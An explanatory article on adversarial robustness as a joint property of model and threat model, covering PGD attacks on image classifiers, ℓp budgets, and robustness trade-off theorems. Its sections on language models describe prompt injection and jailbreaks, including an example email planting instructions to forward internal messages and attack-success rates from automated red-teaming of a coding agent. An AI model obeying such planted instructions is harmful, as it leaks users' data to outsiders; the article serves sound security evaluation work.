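# Robustness as a property of a model and a threat together in security evaluation

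## Attacks, defences and threat models

In machine learning security, robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly while somebody tries to make it fail. Research on it goes back at least to 2004 and grew quickly after 2013, when work on image classifiers showed that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make a classifier misread it. Since about 2023, much of the effort has moved to language models. Evaluators attack a model by searching for inputs that make it fail, and they measure robustness by how often the search succeeds. That success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a claim that a model "is robust" is incomplete without a description of the attacker.

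Tests of Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, show how much a model's measured robustness can depend on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports the results. Opus 5 worked as a coding agent, a program that reads files and runs commands for a user, in 40 scenarios where an attacker could plant instructions in the material it read. Shade, an automated attacker from the security-testing firm Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it reached its goal, was 2.68%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Anthropic's extra filters, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions, lowered the two rates to 0.39% and 18.21%.

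A safety classifier rerouted many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (57% of those that got a valid answer in the test with the earlier Shade), so the numbers describe a system more than a single network. Rerouting probably doesn't explain the jump, though, because Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.15% to 40.30% with its extended reasoning switched off, and Anthropic counted no rerouted requests for it in that test. Opus 5's successor did as well or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later.

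### Small changes to a picture

The vocabulary of attacks, defences and threat models comes from image classifiers, where the definitions are clearest. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, x is a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the label is a digit from 0 to 9.

An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to the original input x but gets the wrong label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an untargeted attacker, who accepts any wrong label, from a targeted attacker, who needs a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) spells out the assumption behind the definition of an adversarial example, which is that a small enough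 change does not change the image's true class. If the label changes, the model has therefore made a mistake.

"Close" needs a ruler, and researchers mostly use three. The ℓ∞ measure (read "ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 measure is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes. Here are two ways of altering a picture with only three pixels:

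| Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| +0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

By ℓ1 the two changes are the same size. By ℓ∞ the concentrated one is three times as large as the spread-out one.

A budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change. The budget and the way that size is measured together determine the perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of an input that the attacker may use. With ℓ∞ and ε = 0.1, the attacker may make the spread-out change to the toy picture but not the concentrated one. With ℓ1 and ε = 0.3, the attacker may make either.

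The sets differ much more on real pictures. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. An attacker with the ℓ∞ budget can shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, a total change of about 235, far beyond the ℓ1 budget. An attacker with the ℓ1 budget can turn ten pixels from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. So a model might correctly classify every picture in one of these two sets and still fail on pictures in the other.

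### How projected gradient descent finds an adversarial example

There are too many allowed pictures to try them all, so attackers search using a loss function L(x, y), which grows as the model's answer for a picture x with true label y gets worse. Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can usually compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

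Projected gradient descent, or PGD, the most common attack on image classifiers, follows the gradient uphill. (The name comes from the mirror-image task of minimising a function.) Under an ℓ∞ limit, the procedure that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe runs like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
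4. Project the result back into the perturbation set by clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Return to step 2, for perhaps a hundred or a thousand rounds, then check whether the model mislabels the final picture.

In symbols, each round computes

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture and Proj is the clipping.

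Suppose an attack on a picture with pixels (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) has a budget of 0.10 per pixel and a step of 0.04. For simplicity, it starts at the picture itself, and the gradient's signs stay at plus, minus, plus. The first round gives (0.54, 0.16, 0.94) and the second gives (0.58, 0.12, 0.98). The third would give (0.62, 0.08, 1.02), which exceeds the budget at every pixel, so clipping returns (0.60, 0.10, 1.00). The attack has now moved each pixel as far as the budget allows, in the direction that seemed to increase the model's error most.

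Changing the distance measure changes only the details of steps 3 and 4. Under ℓ2, the attacker moves along the whole gradient, scaled to a fixed length. Under ℓ1, the steepest move changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this so inefficient that they designed a replacement that changes many pixels at once. The result of an attack therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as the size of the allowed set. A mislabelled picture found by PGD proves a weakness, but if PGD finds none, a better search might still succeed.

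### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models face two main kinds of attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, using an input that gets the model to produce something the developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting an instruction in data the model reads, to divert the model from the user's task.

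Anthropic's example of an injection is an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to a specified address. A user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email, and if the attack works, it sends the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

Neither jailbreaks nor planted instructions have a natural ε limiting the size of the change. A jailbreak need not be a small change to an innocent question, and a planted instruction can run to several paragraphs. Searching for an attack is also harder, because text is discrete and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a suffix of just 20 tokens, which are words or fragments of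 words. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods for text still unreliable and generally recommend searching over the text directly, with evolutionary search, reinforcement learning or people.

### The three parts of a threat model

A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is intended to make attacks fail. A threat model specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a system is claimed to be secure against. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself.

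The attacker's goal in a threat model determines what counts as a successful attack. The maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so getting a harmless program flagged would not count as a success. For a language-model agent, *ARGUS* (2025), a paper on injections hidden in images, video and audio, gives the example of getting the agent to open a risky link.

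An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and its parameters in full, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's scores for every possible next token and those who see only the finished text. The scores help a great deal because an attacker can use them to tell whether a failed attempt came close.

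An attacker's capabilities include what they may alter and by how much. For images, the limit is usually set by a distance measure and a budget, the maximum change allowed under that measure. In malware detection, the size of the change hardly matters, and the main constraint is that the altered program must still do its damage. The attacker in *ARGUS* can add an image to a webpage that the agent will visit but cannot change the developer's instructions to the model. Capabilities also include computing power and the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure in any serious sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

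Newer work on agents describes attackers in more detail. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) keeps goals and knowledge and adds position and persistence. An attacker's position can be that of an outsider who can only place content where the agent may find it, a malicious user with legitimate access, or someone who has compromised a component such as a tool or the model itself. Persistence distinguishes a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions. Both fit under capabilities, but naming position separately is useful because it roughly distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections.

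A model's measured failure rate can differ greatly with where the attack is placed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat and an average of 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process. The figures come from separate tests, so the attack's position may not account for the whole difference.

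### What the attacker knows about the defence

Evaluators of machine-learning defences should assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence. This rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in an 1883 work on military ciphers that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues extend Kerckhoffs's principle to black-box threat models, where the attacker may lack access to the model's parameters but the defence still should not rely on its method staying secret.

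A defender may still keep some information secret, as a cryptographer does with a key. Carlini and colleagues say the secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both requirements. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By the same standard, a large model's parameters seem a poor choice of secret, since a developer whose parameters leak cannot easily train a different model of the same quality.

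The principle also simplifies evaluation, because a defence that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against attackers who have the same powers but know less about the model. A defence that holds against a black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

### Why a claim without a threat model fails

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence proposed without a threat model is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Suppose a developer says only that a classifier is robust. If that means robust against anybody doing anything, the claim is false without any testing, because an attacker could corrupt the network's parameters in memory or repaint a 3 until it really is an 8. If it means robust against reasonable attacks, without defining "reasonable", the developer can dismiss every successful attack as not the kind intended, so no experiment could disprove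 the claim. A threat model avoids both problems by specifying what the attacker can do and know. For example, a single counterexample would disprove the claim that changing each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot make this classifier mislabel a particular picture, even if the attacker has the parameters.

The bargain binds attackers as well. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, then adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ change below 0.1 do not, by themselves, break it. On an MNIST digit, moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 makes an ℓ2 change of 2.8, well outside the claim. Carlini and colleagues regard such a finding as useful, because it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but the defence never promised to stop it. (Whether the promise was worth making is a separate argument, about which attackers are realistic.)

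### Attack, attack family and threat model

An attack is a procedure that searches for an input on which the model fails. PGD with 100 steps and 40 random restarts is one attack, and Shade is another. An attack family is the set of attacks that alter the input in the same way. PGD under an ℓ∞ limit and Boundary Attack++ belong to the same family when both make small changes across the pixels, even though Boundary Attack++ uses the model's decisions instead of its gradient. Rotating the picture and hiding instructions in a document each belong to a different family. The threat model specifies which attacks count. It may include several families, and it includes every attack in each of them, even those that nobody has invented yet.

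When a new attack succeeds inside the threat model, the earlier claim of security was wrong. The two versions of Shade come close to this case. Both trained on the 40 test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so unless the threat model limits the attacker's training, the 2.68% rate came from a weak search and underestimated how exposed Opus 5 was. Anthropic calls this threat model "highly permissive" because real attackers seldom know their target's exact set-up and risk detection with each attempt. That is a good reason to expect lower rates in ordinary use, but it applies to both versions of Shade.

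A robustness claim can be true but too narrow to rely on when a new attack falls outside its threat model. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST classifier to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Its robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under the worst allowed alteration) was 91.4% against the attacks they tried. When they let the attacker choose, for each digit, between such a change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels, accuracy fell to 0.2%. This 2019 result comes from a very simple dataset, but the problem is not limited to handwritten digits. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) describes models hardened against ℓ∞ changes as still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, and reports experiments on photographs in which training against one type of change sometimes made a model less robust to another.

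In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. A static attack set is a fixed list of attack inputs collected before the defence is tested. Anthropic warned in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and used Shade instead. Even Shade can be less than fully adaptive. Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on Opus 5, so the 2.68% doesn't reflect any practice against Opus 5 itself.

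## Robustness as a quantity with two inputs

Because robustness depends on both the model and the attacker, the usual formula for it has a place for each. Tramèr and Boneh define the adversarial risk of a classifier f, over a set S of allowed changes, as

R(f; S) = E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ max_{r ∈ S} 1(f(x + r) ≠ y) ].

In the formula, r is one change from S, and x + r is the altered picture. (For a rotation, the plus sign means applying the change.) The pictures x + r for all r in S form the perturbation set around x. The expression 1(f(x + r) ≠ y) equals 1 if the classifier gives the altered picture a label other than the true label y, and 0 otherwise. The maximum over S is therefore 1 if any allowed change causes a mistake. E averages this maximum over D, the distribution of pictures and labels. So R(f; S) is the share of inputs on which an attacker limited to S can cause a mistake, and robust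 accuracy is 1 − R(f; S).

Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker may choose a different change for each picture. If the average were inside the maximum, the attacker would have to use the same change on every picture, and the risk would be equal or lower.

Strictly speaking, the data distribution D is a third input. Researchers usually hold it fixed by testing every model on the same pictures.

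### Larger sets and several sets

Giving the attacker more options can never lower the risk. Suppose S′ contains every change in S and some others. Any change in S that makes the classifier fail on a picture is also in S′, so every picture that fails under S also fails under S′, and R(f; S) ≤ R(f; S′). When the budget ε is zero, S contains only the change "do nothing", and R(f; S) is the ordinary error rate. As ε grows, the risk rises or stays the same.

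This rule does not apply when neither set contains the other, as with the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets for MNIST. In a comparison on four image collections, *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) found no ℓ1 changes within the ℓ∞ budget and no ℓ∞ changes within the ℓ1 budget.

There are two common ways to summarize risk across several sets S₁, …, Sₙ in a single number. The average risk is the mean of the separate risks, (1/n) Σ R(f; Sᵢ). The union risk is R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ), the risk against an attacker who can pick whichever kind of change works for each input. Union accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model stays correct under every set, is 1 minus the union risk.

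Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly without an attack. An attacker using S₁ can cause errors on pictures 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker using S₂ can cause errors on pictures 3, 4 and 5. Each separate risk is 30%, so the average is also 30%. The union risk is 50%, because an attacker who can use either S₁ or S₂ can cause errors on five pictures. The union risk is always at least as large as the largest separate risk, and so at least as large as the average.

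Tramèr and Boneh consider union risk the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to stick to a change that isn't working. They use average risk mainly because it shows trade-offs clearly, and because a proof that average risk must be high also applies to union risk.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) lists further options. A defender who knows how often each attack will occur can weight the average by those frequencies. A defender can also take the highest of the separate error rates, which is 30% in the ten-picture example. This differs from the union risk because it assumes a weaker attacker, who must use the same kind of change on the whole test set. A third option is to keep the error rates separate and set a limit for each.

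### Changing numbers, changing order and incomplete attacks

"Robustness depends on the threat" can mean that a model's risk changes when S changes. This is true of practically every model, and it need not change how models rank. Every car takes a longer distance to stop in the rain, but a list of cars ordered by stopping distance could be the same in wet and dry conditions.

The phrase can also mean that two models switch order, with f having the lower risk under one set and g under another. Only such a reversal rules out a single ranking of models by robustness.

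Sometimes people mean that a tested attack covers only part of the threat. An attack tries some of the changes in S, so the error it measures is at most R(f; S). Anthropic's two tests of Claude Opus 5 are an example. Computing R(f; S) exactly would solve this measurement problem but would not remove the reversals. Carlini and colleagues describe that computation as usually intractable.

Reversals don't require exotic new attacks, because a change of budget can be enough. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested five small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each network with PGD under three ℓ∞ budgets and recorded the share of pictures it got wrong:

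| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training (on attacked pictures) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Training with a robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wide margins for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training comes first of the five at the smallest budget. At the largest, it is the worst of the four methods designed for robustness. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use for these photographs, so a paper could report any one column in good faith. (Of 22 papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single budget only.)

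Risse and colleagues also prove that there is no general limit on how often the ranking of two models can reverse as the budget increases. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers, one with lower risk at every budget on the first list and the other with lower risk at every budget on the second.

Their networks were tiny by today's standards, but the instability persists in newer models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models at one reference budget. Nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

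One response is to compare models without choosing a single budget. Carlini and colleagues mention a common alternative definition of robustness that needs no ε, the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Scionis and colleagues propose an index that measures how far a model's robust accuracy falls below the best in a pool of models at each budget, then adds up these gaps across the whole range. Both methods give one ranking per distance measure, so users must still choose the measure. Both also decide how much each budget counts, and a user who faces one particular attacker may care about a part of the range where the models rank differently.

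The same structure applies to language models, even without an ε. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model. Their threat model for jailbreaks consists of a success criterion, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The success rate also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, an attacker with 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

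Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of ranking such rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding test prompts doesn't fix the comparison of success rates, just as adding patients would not fix the trial.

### Two classifiers that change places

Tramèr and Boneh give an example, simple enough to check by hand, in which the reversal is nearly total. They borrow the task from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak features, x₁ to x_d. The strong feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, independently of the others.

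Let d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95. A single weak feature is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But there are ten thousand of them, and their sum is a good guide. Consider two classifiers:

- The strong-feature classifier answers with the sign of x₀.
- The summing classifier answers with the sign of x₁ + … + x_d.

Without an attacker, the strong-feature classifier is right 95% of the time. The summing classifier is right when the sum times the label is positive. This product has mean 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and standard deviation √10,000 = 100, so it is positive unless it falls at least two standard deviations below its mean. The summing classifier is therefore right 97.7% of the time.

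An attacker limited to **ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.04** can move every feature by that much. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 can't flip its sign, and the strong-feature classifier keeps its 95% accuracy. To attack the summing classifier, the attacker moves all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 away from the label, which shifts the sum by 400. The mean drops from 200 to −200, two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

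**ℓ1 changes of up to 2.** The attacker can now change the features by a total of at most 2. Changing x₀ by 2 turns +1 into −1 or the reverse, which makes every correct answer of the strong-feature classifier wrong. The attacker leaves the 5% that were already wrong unchanged, so accuracy is 0%. The same attack barely affects the summing classifier. However the attacker distributes the changes, the sum moves by at most 2, which lowers its mean from 200 to 198. That is 1.98 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy is 97.6%.

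| Classifier | No attacker | ℓ∞, 0.04 | ℓ1, 2 | Average of the two threats | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% | 2.3% |

Testing only ℓ∞ changes would lead to the conclusion that the first classifier is robust and the second is broken. Testing only ℓ1 changes would lead to the reverse, and each conclusion would be correct for the threat tested. Tsipras and colleagues, who were studying ℓ∞ attacks, called x₀ the "robust" feature. Tramèr and Boneh start from the idea that whether a feature is robust also depends on the threat.

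### Why no classifier for this task resists both

Tramèr and Boneh prove in their Theorem 1 that no classifier for this task can survive both attacks, even if it uses all the features. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2, which is the risk of a program that ignores its input and always answers +1. They call such a pair of threats mutually exclusive perturbations.

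The proof needs only one specific ℓ∞ change and one specific ℓ1 change. The ℓ∞ attacker moves every weak feature by 2η against the label. This shifts the centre of each feature's bell curve from yη to −yη, so the weak features look as they would for the opposite label, while x₀ is unchanged. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change of ℓ1 size 2, which makes x₀ look as it would for the opposite label and leaves the weak features unchanged.

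Under either attack, the classifier receives an input whose parts disagree. In a (+, −) input, x₀ is distributed as for label +1 and the weak features are distributed as for label −1. A (−, +) input is the reverse. A (+, −) input arises if the true label was +1 and the attacker used the ℓ∞ change, or if the true label was −1 and the attacker used the ℓ1 change. It is impossible to determine from the input which of these happened.

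Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on a (+, −) input, and b the probability that it answers +1 on a (−, +) input. Since the two labels are equally common,

accuracy against the ℓ∞ change = ½a + ½(1 − b),

accuracy against the ℓ1 change = ½b + ½(1 − a).

The two accuracies add up to exactly 1 for any a and b, so their average is ½. Attackers who choose the best change for each input do at least as well as the two in the proof, so the true average accuracy is ½ or less. The strong-feature classifier averages 47.5% instead of 50% because the attacker in the proof always flips x₀, which corrects the 5% of inputs that were already wrong, whereas an attacker choosing the best change would leave those inputs as they are.

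The argument holds for any classifier architecture, model size or amount of training data, but it depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier whose union risk is at most 35% when the ℓ∞ budget is reduced to 1.5η, the ℓ1 budget is raised to 3 and p₀ is about 0.977.

### Rotations and mixed changes

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 extends the conflict to rotations and shifts. They arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature, x₀, vary a little around y instead of equalling +1 or −1. The weak features are interchangeable, so a rotation or shift helps the attacker only by moving x₀ to one of N positions. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction gives N = 7 × 7 = 49.

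A classifier that relies on x₀ resists ℓ∞ changes, but a shift can defeat it by hiding x₀ among the other features. Ignoring all N positions and relying on the remaining weak features protects against the shift but leaves the classifier open to an ℓ∞ attacker. By the theorem, the average risk over the two threats is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so any advantage over guessing shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The proof shows that one unusual value among N noisy ones gets harder to find as N grows, so the attacker can make inputs that are almost indistinguishable from ones where x₀ points to the wrong label.

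For N = 49, η = 2/√d and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has a risk of at most 8% against the ℓ∞ changes, and a different one has a risk of at most 5% against the shifts. But any single classifier in this setting has an average risk of about 42.5% or more.

Even union risk assumes that the attacker picks one kind of change per input. An attacker might combine two kinds, using a fraction β of the budget on one and 1 − β on the other. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, Tramèr and Boneh show that combining two ℓp changes does not help the attacker. Their Theorem 4 shows that combining ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts does help, as long as the classifier gives x₀ the largest weight, all its weights are positive and N is greater than 2.

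For example, suppose a classifier with three features computes 3x₀ + x₁ + x₂ and outputs +1 if the result is positive. The input (1.2, −0.2, 0) has true label +1 and a score of 3.4.

- An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.6 lowers every feature by 0.6. The score drops by 0.6 × 5 = 3.0, to 0.4, and the answer stays correct.
- A spatial attacker can swap x₀ with either neighbour (N = 3). The better swap gives (−0.2, 1.2, 0), with a score of 0.6. The answer stays correct.
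- A mixed attacker uses two thirds of the spatial budget, which still allows the swap with x₁, and one third of the ℓ∞ budget, 0.2 per feature. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.4, and the answer is wrong.

Only the swap with x₁ helped the spatial attacker, so the mixed attacker gives up the rest of the spatial budget in exchange for small changes to every feature. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on real images also did worse against this mixture than against the union of the two attacks.

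Non-linear classifiers can also be vulnerable to mixtures of ℓp changes. One example is the classifier with a union risk of at most 35%. An attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η to shift every weak feature by η, which centres it on zero, and one third of the ℓ1 budget of 3 to change x₀ by 1, which sets it to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier can only guess.

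### From the stylised task to real pictures

None of these theorems proves that real image classifiers face the same conflict. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and is not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice.

The proof of Theorem 1 works because the attacks make the classes overlap, so that a +1 example altered one way looks like a −1 example altered the other way. Real photographs in different classes seem to be much further apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures four image collections and reports that, except for a handful of very noisy examples, images with different labels are separated by about three to seven times the usual attack budget.

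When the two attackers make different kinds of change, the argument behind Theorem 1 would require them to turn two pictures from different classes, such as a cat and a dog, into the same altered picture. They cannot do this with any such pair in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, where Risse and colleagues found that the closest two from different classes are 130.77 apart in ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh's budgets for CIFAR-10 are 4/255 per value in ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, in ℓ1. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the ℓ∞ attacker can cover an ℓ1 distance of at most 3,072 × 4/255 ≈ 48.2. Together the two attackers can cover about 56, less than half the distance between the closest pair.

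So there is a function that labels all of those pictures correctly under both threats. But the measurements cover only a finite sample of the photographs a classifier might be given, and training won't necessarily find such a function. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that networks learn superficial statistics of the data that behave rather like the weak features in the stylised task. If so, trained networks could show the trade-off even on data where it is avoidable.

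Only experiments can show how large the trade-off is, and the results may not match the theorem. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mutually exclusive perturbations" more loosely, for pairs where improving robustness to one kind of change inevitably harms robustness to the other. In the paper's measurements, however, the harm often went in only one direction.

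### When one model is simply more robust

People do say that one model is more robust than another, and sometimes they are entitled to. Let T be the collection of threats under consideration. If

R(f; S) ≤ R(g; S) for every S in T,

and the inequality is strict for at least one S, then f dominates g, and "f is more robust than g" is true whichever threat in T turns up. The attacker has dropped out of the sentence because the attacker's choice no longer affects the answer.

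If T is the three ℓ∞ budgets and we treat the measured errors as the true ones, dominance orders six of the ten pairs among Risse and colleagues' five networks. All four robust training methods dominate standard training. Two of them, training with a robust loss and combining wide margins with adversarial training, also dominate the method with wide margins for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. In the other four pairs, including adversarial training against training with a robust loss, the order depends on the budget, so neither network is more robust overall.

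When no model dominates the rest, it is useful to identify the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applies this idea to pixel changes and spatial changes, and trains models at different points along the trade-off. One of these models had the best overall score in the comparison, but the model most robust to a particular kind of change was usually one trained for that kind alone. Choosing between two such models requires deciding which attacks matter more, and further measurement of the models can't settle that. Setting a separate limit for each attack, an option from Dai and colleagues, is one way to record the decision.

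One model's dominance over another holds only for the threats in T. Adding a threat to T can end it, even if the new threat is not very different from the old ones. Risse and colleagues give an example with two linear classifiers. One is more robust at every ℓ∞ budget, but the other is more robust at some ℓ2 budgets.

A model can have lower risk than another under each kind of change separately but higher risk under their union. In the ten-picture example, suppose f loses pictures 1 to 3 to S₁ and pictures 4 to 6 to S₂, while g loses pictures 1 to 4 to each. Then f has the lower risk under each kind of change (30% against 40%), but an attacker who can choose between them can spoil six of f's pictures and only four of g's. If real attackers can choose, T has to include the union, and if they can combine changes, it has to include the mixtures too.

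## How far robustness to one attack family carries over to another

Researchers measure how much robustness carries over by training a model against one kind of change and then attacking it with another. Most use adversarial training, in which they attack the current model at every step and update it on the altered pictures. Interpreting the model's score requires two other scores under the same attack, one from an undefended model and one from a model trained against that attack. If those are 0% and 70%, a score of 35% means half of the available protection carried over.

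### Pixel changes on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255. They trained one network against each kind of change and two networks against both. For the joint training, they made an ℓ∞ version and an ℓ1 version of every training picture. One network learned from both versions, the other only from whichever had the higher loss. Robust accuracy on 1,000 test pictures, in per cent, was:

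| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both versions | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| The worse version only | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Each network gained some protection against the kind of change it wasn't trained on, but the amounts were very different. The ℓ1-trained network scored 53.4% against ℓ∞ changes, three quarters of what training on ℓ∞ changes achieved. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 16.4% against ℓ1 changes, a quarter of what training on ℓ1 changes achieved. The ℓ1-trained network therefore does more than three times as well against an attacker who can use either kind, although a test of ℓ∞ changes alone would favor the ℓ∞-trained one.

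Joint training helped, but the joint network was somewhat less accurate on each attack than the specialist for that attack. A single network that matched both specialists could reach a union accuracy of 66.2% if its failures under the two attacks fell on the same pictures. The best joint network reached 61.1%. Its failures did mostly coincide, so most pictures were either safe from both kinds of change or safe from neither. If the failures had been independent, its accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5% on the separate attacks would have given a union accuracy of about 41%.

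Both joint networks classified all of their training pictures correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training pictures because training found no features that resist both changes. That explanation fits the conflict in their theorems, but a weakness in the training method could equally explain the result.

### Rotations, shifts and combined changes

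Much less robustness carries over between pixel changes and rotations or shifts of the image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. Against these, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had about 9% accuracy, hardly better than the undefended network's 5.9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes. The better of two jointly trained networks reached a union accuracy of 65.7%.

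That network's accuracy still fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker could split the budget between a smaller rotation or shift and a smaller ℓ∞ change. On MNIST, the same mixture cut accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 had much less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, a drop roughly equal to the sampling error for 1,000 pictures.

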